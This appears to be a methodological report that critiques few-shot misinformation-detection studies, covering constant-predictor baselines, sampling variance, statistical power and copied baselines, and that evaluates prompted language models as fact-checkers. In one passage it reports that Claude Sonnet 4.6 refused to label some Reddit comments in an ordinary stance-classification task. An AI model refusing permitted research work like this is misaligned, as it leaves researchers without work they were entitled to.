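With 50 examples, UnifiedM2 averages a macro-F1 of 70.3, adapters alone 67.1, and adapters with linguistic features 73.3. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Merenda and Gómez Pérez report the score of a classifier that always predicts the same class on these tasks, or how much scores vary with the sample of examples. Unless credited to a paper, the reference scores, margins and probabilities below are new calculations from the published scores and class counts.

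### Scores that match a constant predictor

On the COVID-19 falsehood task, a classifier that always answers "no" is 86% accurate and, by the p/(1+p) formula, has a macro-F1 of 46.2. The fourth column below gives the same reference score for every task, using Merenda and Gómez Pérez's class counts:

| Task | Texts | Positive texts | Always the majority label | Plain RoBERTa, 25 and 50 examples | Adapters alone, 10 / 25 / 50 examples |
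|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 1,594 | 816 | 33.9 | 56.4 | 38.4 / 50.9 / 63.5 |
| Fake articles | 202 | 91 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 69.9 / 76.3 / 78.4 |
| Fake headlines | 170 | 80 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 33.6 / 77.5 / 77.8 |
| COVID-19 check-worthiness | 504 | 305 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 67.6 / 58.2 / 70.0 |
| COVID-19 falsehood | 260 | 37 | 46.2 | 46.4 | 45.6 / 45.9 / 45.9 |

Lee and colleagues list balanced versions of the two fake news sets, on which a constant predictor scores 33.3. Either way, plain RoBERTa is within two points of the reference on four tasks. The adapters learned nothing useful about false claims at any of the three sizes. With 10 examples they score 45.6, while always answering "no" on the remaining 250 tweets would score at least 46.0. A score slightly below that is what would happen if the classifier flagged three or four tweets and was wrong every time.

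A classifier that always predicts the same label cannot have a macro-F1 above 50, so plain RoBERTa must have used both labels to score 56.4 on propaganda. Yet this score, like the other four, is the same with 25 and 50 examples, although each is an average over three runs with different examples and the test sets differ by 25 texts. A copying error in the table seems a more likely explanation than coincidence. UnifiedM2's 28-point lead over plain RoBERTa with 50 examples depends on these scores, so it is safer to ignore that lead.

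Averages over the five tasks can also hide a classifier that always predicts the same label. With 50 examples, the linguistic features raise the adapters' average by 6.2 points. On the falsehood task, they raise the score from 45.9 to 71.5, because the classifier with features starts to detect false claims. On the other four tasks, they add 1.4 points on average and lower the score on two. With 10 and 25 examples, the falsehood scores are 45.6 and 45.9 respectively, with or without the features.

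The choice of measure matters as much as the reference. Yue and colleagues report an F1 of 0.951 on CoAID for a language model that always gave the majority answer. The score is high because they count "true" as the positive class and about 91% of the texts are true. MetaAdapt's F1 there is lower, at 0.948, but its balanced accuracy is 0.825, against 0.5 for always giving the majority answer, so it did learn to tell some false texts from true ones. Based on the published figures, it caught about 72% of the false texts, and about half of the texts it flagged were false.

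### Which examples the sample contains

Ten random tweets from the falsehood set contain 1.4 false claims on average, but 21% of such samples contain none and 36% contain exactly one. Lee and colleagues averaged three samples per cell, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the three had no example of the class the classifier was supposed to find. Merenda and Gómez Pérez trained on only eight of the ten tweets, which raises the chance of having no false claim to 29% per sample.

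A classifier that trains only on "no" examples can hardly learn to answer anything else. A score of about 46 with 10 examples may therefore come from a poor method or an unlucky sample, and a single average doesn't show which.

The published curves show other signs of luck. More examples should not make a classifier much worse, but the adapters with features fall from 82.0 to 74.9 on fake articles when the number of examples doubles from 25 to 50. The adapters alone fall from 67.6 to 58.2 on check-worthiness when it rises from 10 to 25. Merenda and Gómez Pérez used three seeds for their experiments on full datasets but don't mention any repeats for the few-shot ones. If each score comes from a single run and the true curve is flat or rising, drops of seven to nine points suggest that scores vary by at least about five points from run to run.

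UnifiedM2's scores are steadier. On all five tasks, they rise each time the number of examples increases, so the evidence that more labels help is much stronger than the evidence about which method is best.

### How many samples a comparison needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a method's score across random samples of training examples, which is the typical distance of one sample's score from the method's average. If each of two methods runs on $R$ independent samples, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

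$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/R}$$

and a difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 8 points. This is an assumption, since neither paper reports a spread. A two-point difference then becomes significant at about 120 samples per method.

Even 120 is too few for a reliable experiment. If the true gap is two points, the measured gap will be below two about half the time, so half of such experiments would miss it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of an experiment, and by convention an experiment needs at least 80%. The number of samples for 80% power is

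$$R = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap between the methods. These are the approximate numbers of samples per method:

| Spread across samples ($\sigma$) | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 98 | 44 | 16 |
| 8 points | 251 | 112 | 40 |
| 12 points | 565 | 251 | 90 |

Spreads of this size are realistic. In *FLEX*, a benchmark for few-shot learning on text, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) tested a model on a two-label task, judging whether one science sentence follows from another. The standard deviation was 9.9 points with four examples per class, 5.2 with eight and 4.6 with sixteen. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) trained a model on four different sets of 32 examples for each of several language tasks. When they chose the settings by cross-validation,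 accuracy varied by 1.6 to 7.0 points, and the F1 on one small task varied by 10.3. So 8 points is a reasonable guess for about 10 examples and probably somewhat high for 50, but it may be too low for a macro-F1 that depends on a rare class.

With three runs per method and $\sigma = 8$, a gap on one task has to be about 18 points to be significant in an ordinary t-test. Averaging over five tasks, for 15 runs per method, lowers the threshold to about 5.7 points, or about 4.5 if the four single-dataset models vary independently of one another. UnifiedM2's leads over the single-dataset models with 10 and 25 examples are under two points, far below either threshold. Its 5.1-point lead with 50 examples falls between the two.

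Counting wins leads to a similar conclusion. UnifiedM2 is ahead in 12 of 15 cells, but the cells are not independent, because they cover five tasks at three sizes each and use the same encoders throughout. If they were independent, chance alone would produce at least 12 wins only 2% of the time. After averaging over the sizes, UnifiedM2 is ahead on four of the five tasks, and chance alone would produce at least four wins 19% of the time.

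Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they find. If a gap must be at least 18 points to be significant, and the true gap is two points, then any significant win overstates the difference at least ninefold. Card and colleagues describe this as a general problem with underpowered experiments, and the problem gets worse when researchers publish mainly their significant results.

### How many texts remain for testing

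Lee and colleagues list 182 fake news articles, so 132 remain for testing after training on 50. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ texts, the 95% interval is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 74% on 132 articles has a 95% margin of error of 7.5 points either way, so the interval includes the single-dataset average of 67.3. (UnifiedM2's published 74.2 is a macro-F1, but the two measures are usually close on a nearly balanced set.) On about 21,000 propaganda sentences, the margin would be only 0.6 points, so almost all the uncertainty there comes from which 50 sentences the classifier trained on.

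Macro-F1 needs its own confidence interval formula because, with two classes, the rare class counts for half the score. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) derives one. In its example of 100 items in three classes, accuracy is 0.87 (interval 0.80 to 0.94) and macro-F1 is 0.69 (0.56 to 0.82). The macro-F1 interval is about twice as wide, partly because one class has only seven items.

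The same formula works for two classes. Suppose that 30 false claims remain among the 210 falsehood tweets left after training on 50. A classifier that catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 14 other tweets has a macro-F1 of 71.4, close to the published 71.5 for the adapters with features. The formula gives a margin of 8.7 points either way. Catching one more false claim would raise the score by 1.4 points.

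These intervals are too narrow for small test sets. When Takahashi and colleagues simulated a problem in which one class had 80% of the items, the nominal 95% interval for macro-F1 contained the true value 91% of the time with 100 items, 86% with 50 and 79% with 25. This method is a poor choice for someone who labels 50 texts, trains on 40 and measures macro-F1 on the other ten.

Testing two classifiers on the same texts allows a more precise comparison. McNemar's test uses only the texts that exactly one of them gets right. Even so, Card and colleagues estimate that on a language benchmark with 147 test items, an improvement over the best model must exceed about 5.3 points to be detected reliably. Papers claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points on this benchmark. The best model was already 94.5% accurate, so a new one would disagree with it on few items. Two classifiers with around 74%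 accuracy probably disagree more often. If they disagree on 20% of 132 articles, the true gap must be about 11 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Drawing again from the same small dataset

Repeated sampling reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of training examples, but every sample draws on the same few texts. Ninety samples of 50 from 202 articles give a precise average for those 202 articles. For new articles of the same kind, a score of 74% would still have a margin of error of about six points, because the estimate is based on only 202 articles.

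Few-shot studies usually draw hundreds of small tasks from one dataset and let the same images appear in several of them. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the margin of error on image datasets. On a set of 840 texture images, one method's score had a margin of 0.5 points across 600 such tasks. When no image could appear twice, the margin was 4.5 points. The smaller margin is correct for a claim about those 840 images, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions beyond them.

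To compare two methods, Lafargue and colleagues recommend running both on the same samples and analysing the differences in score. Some samples are hard for every method, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of samples needed is multiplied by $1-\rho$. In their road-sign example, the correlation across tasks was 0.675, so the 251 samples in the table above become about 82. Pairing can also reverse a result, as in one of their comparisons, where the ordinary intervals significantly favoured one method and the paired test significantly favoured the other.

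Lee and colleagues don't state whether their models trained on the same samples. Merenda and Gómez Pérez could have paired their results with UnifiedM2's only if they had the earlier study's samples, and the evidence suggests they didn't run UnifiedM2.

### Scores taken from an earlier paper

Of the 15 few-shot scores that Merenda and Gómez Pérez list for UnifiedM2, 14 match Lee and colleagues' table after the second decimal is cut off. The other, for check-worthiness with 25 examples, is 64.4 instead of 66.4, which looks like a typing error. The lower score reduces UnifiedM2's average from 61.1 to 60.6 and slightly widens the new model's lead.

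Copying a baseline is common and saves a lot of computing, but it assumes that the test data are the same. Here they are not:

| Dataset | Lee and colleagues | Merenda and Gómez Pérez |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 21,230 sentences | 1,594 items, listed as articles |
| Fake articles (PolitiFact) | 91 fake, 91 true | 91 fake, 111 true |
| Fake headlines (BuzzFeed) | 120 fake, 120 true | 80 fake, 90 true |
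| COVID-19 check-worthiness | 504 tweets | 504 tweets |

Only the check-worthiness sets are the same size. On that task, the adapters with features lead UnifiedM2 by 6.3 points with 10 examples, 3.6 with 25 (using the original 66.4) and 1.7 with 50. Training on 50 tweets leaves 454 for testing, so a score of about 74 has a margin of error of around four points, not counting variation from which tweets were chosen for training.

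Copies of a dataset with the same name can contain different items. The PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet originally had 624 real and 432 fake items. *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection* (2021) reports that a download recovered only 610 real and 401 fake items, probably because Twitter had removed some of the posts. So a score "on PolitiFact" may come from 182, 202, 1,011 or 1,056 items. A study that compares its method with a published one should rerun the published method on its own copy of the data, or at least publish the list of items it used.

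### Labels that the count leaves out

"Ten examples" should mean that the researcher used ten labels from the target dataset. Perez and colleagues argue that this total has to include every example that influenced any decision, such as what learning rate to use, how to word a prompt or when to stop training. Researchers with hundreds of validation labels could train on them, so a fair comparison is with a classifier trained on those labels.

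Choosing settings with extra labeled data can raise a few-shot score by as much as the gaps between methods. Perez and colleagues tested a leading few-shot method that had used validation data to choose two settings. Across eight language tasks, it averaged 77.2 with the best settings, which require extra labels to identify. With settings chosen by cross-validation within the 32 training examples, it averaged 73.0, slightly worse than the 73.9 average over all the settings they tried. Their preliminary analysis suggests that choosing better-than-average settings takes several thousand examples.

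The three misinformation studies use target labels differently:

| Study | Target labels in training | Other target labels that may have shaped the model | Different samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 10, 25 or 50 | none described | three |
| Merenda and Gómez Pérez | 8, 20 or 40 | 2, 5 or 10 for validation, and possibly all labels when they chose the features | not stated |
| Yue and colleagues | 20 | the rest of the validation set, to choose the best model | one |

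Yue and colleagues repeated training three times on the same 20 examples, so their repeats measure the randomness of training but not the effect of which examples were chosen. Even so, the standard deviation reached 6.2 points on one pair of datasets. Using a different 20 examples could easily shift the score further.

On MetaAdapt's learning curve, balanced accuracy rises from 0.825 to 0.876 on CoAID and falls from 0.884 to 0.865 on ANTiVax when the number of examples per class increases from 10 to 15. Both changes are about as large as the reported variation between runs.

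### What a new head shows about the encoder

Each test on a new task trained a new head on target labels, so a high few-shot score is evidence that the encoder's features make the task easier to learn. It doesn't settle what the classifier has learned, because the label definition still comes from the target examples.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their results make a case for unifying several kinds of misinformation. It's useful to separate the claims that this could mean, since each needs a different test:

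| Claim | Test that would support it | In the published few-shot tables? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training makes a new task easier to learn | A new head on a few labels, against an equally well-tuned encoder without that training | Partly: plain RoBERTa barely trained |
| The gain comes from training on misinformation in particular | The same comparison with an encoder trained on as much unrelated labelled text | No |
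| One classifier covers several types | An existing head on a new dataset, with no target labels | No |
| The result holds for later texts | Training examples from one period, test texts from a later one | No |
| The result holds for a type of misinformation | A second dataset of the same type from different makers | No |

The second claim matters because training on almost any labelled tasks can help with new ones. Bragg and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of ordinary language tasks, such as classifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given a few examples of tasks it had not trained on, the model reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 54.3% without the mixture. That gain had nothing to do with misinformation, so some of UnifiedM2's advantage might remain if its source data were replaced by 30,854 labelled product reviews and questions.

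The third claim would matter most to a platform, but it has the least support. Lee and colleagues don't report applying any of UnifiedM2's four original heads to the five new tasks. Even if one of them worked, it would follow its source dataset's label rule, so the bound from earlier in the report would limit its accuracy wherever the target rule differs.

Random splits can overstate how well a classifier will perform on later texts, even when the training set is small. In Lee and colleagues' test on COVID-19 check-worthiness, the 50 training tweets and the 454 test tweets come from one random split, so they cover the same topics and period. The resulting score doesn't show how well the classifier would handle later rumours.

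### What tens of labels can show

A few dozen labels are much more useful for detecting a failure than for ranking methods. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on its source dataset. Someone spends an afternoon labeling 50 random target texts, without training on any of them, and the classifier gets 30 right. Its estimated accuracy on the target is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true figure is very probably below 75%, which is low enough to show that the classifier doesn't carry over.

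The same 50 labels provide weaker evidence of success than of failure. With 45 correct, the interval for accuracy is roughly 79% to 96%, which is compatible with no loss or with twice as many errors as on the source. If all 50 are correct, the error rate could still be up to about 6%.

Recall is harder to measure for rare classes. Fifty random tweets from the falsehood set contain about seven false claims. If the classifier finds five of the seven, its recall is 71%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 92%. A more precise estimate requires more false claims. An evaluator can, for example, check a random sample of the texts the classifier flags and a separate random sample of those it doesn't, then weight each group's results by its share of all the texts.

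If the labels are for training, tens of them can show:

- whether a method learns anything, if its score is far above both the constant predictor and random guessing across many samples;
- whether one method is much better than another, with a gap of perhaps 10 points or more on several tasks;
- roughly how steep the learning curve is, and so whether labelling another 50 texts is worth the time.

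Fifty labels are too few to both train a classifier and measure its performance precisely, because every label kept for testing is one fewer for training. Cross-validation uses every label for both, but it estimates the average performance of classifiers trained on slightly fewer texts than the final one, and with 50 texts the margin of error is still above 10 points. For a decision with real consequences, it is better to train on all 50 and label a few hundred more texts for a test set.

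### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers with fully labelled datasets can simulate the few-shot setting as often as they like. To test whether training on several kinds of misinformation helps with a new kind, they could do this:

1. **Choose two target datasets of the same type.** BABE and BASIL both label biased sentences, for instance, but they have different makers and rules. If the encoder will be tested on BASIL, it must not have trained on BASIL, as UnifiedM2 did.
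2. **Set aside the test texts first.** With 1,000 test texts, the margin at 74% accuracy is under three points. If the texts have dates, the test set should come from after the last training text. A second test set from the same period as the training texts would show how much the change of date costs.
3. **Fix all settings on a different dataset.** Perez and colleagues advise against reusing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark, and against testing more than once.
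4. **Draw at least 90 samples at each size.** In Bragg and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals were accurate to within one percentage point only with more than 60 samples. They settled on 90, with about 470 test texts each. Sizes of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 would give a usable learning curve, and each larger sample should contain the smaller one.
5. **Stratify the samples by class.** Each sample should have roughly the target's class shares, with at least one or two texts from the rare class. Because finding the rare texts takes extra labels in practice, the study should also include purely random samples or count those labels.
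6. **Give every method the same samples.** This makes a paired comparison possible, and it requires no extra labelling.

What a few-shot score shows depends on the baselines it is compared with. The experiment needs a constant predictor, a linear model on word counts, a plain encoder with well-tuned adapters, and an encoder trained on unrelated labelled text. It also needs a separate score for each of the four single-dataset encoders, since an average hides the best one. Bragg and colleagues point out that in image classification, several years of few-shot techniques did no better than a simple, carefully tuned baseline.

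For the comparison itself, the researchers would calculate the difference between two methods on every sample. An interval for the average difference has to allow for both the training samples and the test texts. A bootstrap can do this:

1. Choose 90 of the 90 samples at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Choose the test texts in the same way.
3. Recalculate the average difference in macro-F1.
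4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

*Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* describes a simpler bootstrap for another classification task. It uses 1,000 resamples of each model's predictions for most measures and Takahashi and colleagues' formula for F1. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, provide software to calculate how many test items are needed to compare two F1 scores. The calculation assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent, but classifiers built on the same encoder tend to fail on the same texts. The bootstrap is therefore preferable when the individual predictions are available.

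The training would take only about five days on one graphics card, and the work is easy to divide among several. Bragg and colleagues estimated that training their model on one few-shot sample takes about 97 seconds of graphics-card time. Five encoder-based methods, five sizes, 90 samples and two target datasets require 4,500 training runs.

Published results from such an experiment should include every sample's score, so that others can run paired tests against their own methods. They should also include the spread of the scores and the results for the worst tenth of samples, because someone adapting a classifier gets only one sample and can't judge from an average over 90 how low their score could be.

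The learning curves can also show how many target labels the earlier training replaces, which is a more practical measure than points of macro-F1. The published averages allow a rough estimate. With 50 examples, UnifiedM2 leads the plain encoder with adapters by 3.2 points. Between 25 and 50 examples, UnifiedM2 gains 0.37 points per extra label and the adapters gain 0.22. At those rates, the lead equals the gain from about 9 to 15 more labelled texts. The two studies used different test data and the lead may be noise, but if the estimate is roughly right, training on 30,854 source labels saved the user about an hour of labelling.

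## Using a large language model in place of a trained classifier

Prompting a language model involves no training on a source dataset, so it doesn't teach the model that "Paul" goes with true tweets in Twitter15 or that Reuters prose goes with real articles in ISOT. But the model's definition of misinformation comes from its general training and the wording of the prompt, and may not match the target benchmark's labels. The model may also have trained on the benchmark, or on the fact-checks used to label it.

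### Scores against trained classifiers

Trained classifiers are usually more accurate than prompted language models on the benchmark they were trained on. *Truth over Tricks* reports average accuracies over 16 datasets of 53.9% for Mistral and 58.8% for Llama 3, both prompted, compared with 78.1% for BERT and 80.2% for DeBERTa. BERT and DeBERTa were kept frozen, as in the tests with reversed correlations. The prompted models' accuracy changed much less when the texts were reworded.

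The gap of 19 to 26 points comes from testing the encoders on the dataset they trained on. Someone with a new dataset needs to compare prompting with a classifier trained elsewhere. The GPT-4 scores that Thibault and colleagues published, from a model released in early 2024, allow a rough comparison with the five-dataset rumour matrix of Ni and colleagues:

| F1 | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
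| BERT trained on the same dataset | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Best BERT trained on another dataset | 47.7 | 60.6 |
| Average BERT trained on another dataset | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4 without search | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4 with search | 57.7 | 49.2 |

Without search, GPT-4 beats all four transferred classifiers on Twitter15 and three of the four on Twitter16. It scores far below BERT trained on the same dataset, but the posting date alone predicts these labels with an F1 above 80, so part of BERT's lead probably comes from a shortcut. The two studies may have used different copies of the datasets, and GPT-4's training data may include articles about these rumours. In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) also found, on their own data, that BERT trained on other datasets did worse than zero-shot prompting.

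A small prompted model can do worse than a classifier applied outside its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on misinfo-general, which contains 4.2 million articles with publisher labels, and it had an MCC of 0.25. Their fine-tuned model had an MCC of 0.46 on articles from its training year and 0.33 on articles from other years. Llama took about 70 hours on one graphics card to label the collection, compared with 12.5 hours to train and test each fine-tuned model.

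Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, compared six fine-tuned models with seven prompted ones on seven datasets of deceptive text. The table gives the best weighted F1 of each kind:

| Dataset | Texts | Best fine-tuned | Best prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 1,600 | 92.5 | 72.1 |
| Opinion essays | 1,212 | 69.7 | 62.5 |
| Book reviews | 236 | 100 | 91.9 |
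| Italian court testimony | 2,147 | 72.0 | 66.2 |
| US trial testimony | 121 | 77.8 | 84.6 |
| LIAR | 12,791 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| FakeNewsNet | 422 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning won on six of the seven datasets, all except the US trials. But its scores put a prompted GPT-4o slightly ahead on LIAR and show a tie on FakeNewsNet. Neither result means much, because the FakeNewsNet test set has only about 42 texts, and the prompted scores are the best of 42 combinations of model and prompt, against six fine-tuned models.

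Fine-tuning clearly does better on reviews and essays, where the label depends on whether the writer lied about an experience or opinion, and knowledge of the world helps little. It has no lead on LIAR and FakeNewsNet, the only two datasets about public events.

### The definition a prompted model applies

Thibault and colleagues used the same GPT-4 method on 24 claim datasets. With search, its F1 ranged from 30.8 on PubHealthTab, a set of health claims, to 90.6 on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Some of this range reflects how many claims in each dataset a system can settle, as the earlier correlation with feasibility suggests. The rest may come from labeling rules that differ from those GPT-4 applies.

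Large language models can do poorly on fine-grained labels even when the prompt defines them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models a description of each of PolitiFact's six ratings and asked them to rate about 6,000 claims. Standard models without search had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with about 0.17 for random guessing. Reasoning at length before answering did not consistently help. Where it did, the average gain was 0.06, and one Gemini model scored 0.03 lower. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

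Scores look much better with only two labels. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of X's system for letting users add corrections to posts, tested a GPT model on 1,065 PolitiFact statements. The test left out 255 statements, apparently those rated in the middle of the scale. The model correctly identified 82% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones, for an accuracy of 80%.

Always answering "false" would be 95% accurate, because 1,016 of the 1,065 statements are false. The model's recalls imply a macro-F1 of about 0.58, compared with 0.49 for always answering "false". The model clearly separates the two classes, but only about one in six of the statements it called true in this archive were true.

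A prompted model may also rely on wording. Modzelewski and colleagues asked five models to look for persuasion strategies in a text, such as attacks on someone's reputation, before deciding whether it was disinformation. This step raised the average F1 from 0.711 to 0.815. Without it, F1 averaged 0.753 on texts where a model had found at least one strategy and 0.368 on texts where it had found none. The researchers conclude that disinformation without persuasive wording is particularly hard to detect.

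The difference in F1 between those two groups is partly due to their different shares of disinformation. The models found a strategy in 92% of the disinformation texts and 72% of the credible ones. If a third of all texts are disinformation, as in the two datasets that Modzelewski and colleagues built, disinformation makes up about 39% of the texts with a strategy and 13% of those without one. Always answering "disinformation" would then give an F1 of 0.56 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The models beat these baselines by 0.19 and 0.15, so the difference between the groups is much smaller after subtracting the baselines.

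Safety training can also affect the labels a large language model assigns. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* compares how well models classify commenters' stances in 900 Reddit comments that respond to three false claims. Fine-tuned RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.62, against 0.50 for the best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Every prompted model missed many comments that expressed belief in the false claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.17 on that class when the prompt used generic label names, and it refused to label some comments.

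### Valid answers that count as errors

A benchmark counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label, even if the label is debatable. For example, GPT-4 rejected the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place" on the grounds that Vietnam is a country. That objection is pedantic, but it doesn't reflect a mistaken belief about Vietnam.

To find out how often this happens, two experts read the reasoning behind samples of GPT-4's answers in Thibault and colleagues' study. They judged whether the evidence and argument were valid, whatever the label:

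| Dataset | Wrong by label: valid / invalid | Right by label: valid / invalid |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | 55 / 30 of 100 | 76 / 1 of 100 |
| FEVER | 38 / 34 of 100 | not tested |
| MM-COVID | 39 / 3 of 70 | 89 / 0 of 100 |

On LIAR-New, more than half of the language model's answers that were marked wrong had valid reasoning. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy against the labels is a reasonable lower bound on a language model's performance but a terrible upper bound.

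How far the true figure lies above the lower bound is uncertain, because the experts apparently reached no shared verdict on many answers. Suppose GPT-4 matches 70% of LIAR-New's labels, close to its F1 of 69.7. If only answers with agreed valid reasoning count, its accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.76 + 0.3 \times 0.55 = 0.70$$

If the unresolved answers count as well, it is

$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0.90$$

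The experts initially agreed on only 60% of the LIAR-New answers, so "valid" is itself a noisy label.

This flaw distorts comparisons with fine-tuned classifiers. A classifier trained on LIAR-New can learn that PolitiFact often rates a statement together with the video it came with, and so correctly answer "false" when the words alone are true. A prompted model that judges only the words would answer "true" and be marked wrong. Part of a fine-tuned model's lead on its own benchmark may therefore come from learning the dataset's conventions, which won't help on another dataset.

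Thibault and colleagues also had a GPT-4 model score, from 0 to 10, how much the system's explanation contradicted the professional fact-check. When they counted explanations scoring 3 or less as valid, the results matched the experts' judgments 68% of the time on LIAR-New. They chose the cutoff that worked best on those same answers, so the figure is probably a little high. As a simpler check, they recommend reading at least 25 answers that match the labels and 25 that don't before trusting any score.

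### Reading an answer from the activations

A model may encode information about a claim that doesn't show up in its written answer. *Latent Fact-Checking* tries to recover it from the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text:

1. Append a true-or-false question to each training claim and make two copies, one ending with the answer "true" and one with "false".
2. Record the activations at the last word piece of each copy. The average difference between the two sets is a direction.
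3. Run new claims through the model without the question, and measure how far the activations lie along this direction.
4. Train a small classifier on labelled claims to turn that measurement into "true" or "false".

The experiment used 200 labelled claims per dataset for training, including 60 to choose the network layer, and 100 for testing. It covered 11 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies, calculated from the published scores:

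| Dataset | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt | Activation direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| FACTors | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| LIAR | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The paper's discussion attributes the FACTors figures to LIAR and the LIAR figures to FACTors, so those two rows may be swapped. With 100 test claims, each model's score has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

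The method does well on two of the datasets, but it uses far more labels than the prompts do. It also relies on a source dataset again, which brings back the uneven transfer described earlier. The paper suggests that larger models lose less accuracy on a new dataset, but the two models it names as losing the most, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, are among the largest it tested.

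AVeriTeC's labels depend on evidence from the web, so a plausible claim can be false for reasons that don't appear in its wording. For models with about a billion parameters, accuracy on AVeriTeC stayed between 55% and 60% as the number of training claims rose from 10 to 200, while accuracy on FACTors rose from about 60% to 75%.

### What the model already knows

Larger prompted models can beat a fine-tuned classifier on the misinfo-general benchmark. Verhoeven and colleagues tested two reasoning models on a subset of 28,000 articles, at most 120 per publisher. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.52, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.46 and the fine-tuned classifier 0.41. The published F1 scores imply accuracies of about 77%, 73% and 71%, respectively.

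These results probably overstate how well the prompted models would do on unfamiliar news. The articles date from 2017 to 2022, so the models may have trained on them or on later coverage of the same events. Their written reasoning often mentions the reliability of outlets and people quoted in an article. The labels are also public ratings of publishers, so a model that recognises the outlet may have seen its rating in training. The subset is also harder for the fine-tuned classifier, because limiting the number of articles per publisher gives more weight to small publishers, on which the classifier does worst.

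Information in the model about which outlets are unreliable is a legitimate advantage for a platform that mostly deals with established sites, but it doesn't help with a site that launched last week. The score on old articles doesn't show how well the model would do on each kind of site.

A model may have seen the labels in training and still be unable to reproduce them. PolitiFact's verdicts have been on the web since 2007, yet the standard models that DeVerna and colleagues tested scored close to chance on its six ratings. A high score on an old benchmark could therefore come from memory, general knowledge or reasoning.

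Researchers can't settle what a model knows by asking it. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 answered 76% of a set of factual questions correctly but reported knowing only 38% of the facts. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to chance on events after the second quarter of 2021, but it still reported knowing about events from the next seven quarters.

The developer's stated cutoff date is also only a rough guide. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers add newer text at later stages of training.

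### Claims newer than the model

Claims about events after a model's training are a better test of whether it benefits from memory. Modzelewski and colleagues built two datasets of articles from 2024 onwards, one labelled by trained annotators and fact-checkers and the other drawn from an EU database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. Plain prompts had an average F1 of 0.721 on these and 0.705 on three older datasets, including ISOT and CoAID. The models therefore showed no sign of doing better on texts they might have trained on. But the two groups also differ in topic, length and label rule, and the newer one contains only articles, so these differences could hide a benefit from memory.

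*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) controls the date more carefully. It uses 737 news events from November 2025 and 4,392 claims about them, written by OpenAI's o4-mini and checked by people. Each claim is real, fake or ambiguous, and models judge it using evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. GPT-5.2's stated cutoff is August 2025, so it couldn't have learned about these events in training.

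There are two ways of scoring. The first uses the final verdict at every date. The second changes the label to "ambiguous" whenever a person couldn't have decided from the evidence available at that point:

| Model | Final verdict, accuracy: 3 days before | On the day | 3 days after | Adjusted label, 3 days before: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 64.2 |
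| GPT-5.1 | 51.9 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 68.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 66.7 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 72.3 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 |
| Always "ambiguous" | about 34 | about 34 | about 34 | 84.2 | 30.5 |

The last row is a new calculation from the class counts. Accuracy rises by 23 to 29 points once the models have evidence from the day of the event. Before the event, every model in the table is less accurate than always answering "ambiguous", but all have a much higher macro-F1, so they identify some of the claims that the early evidence settles.

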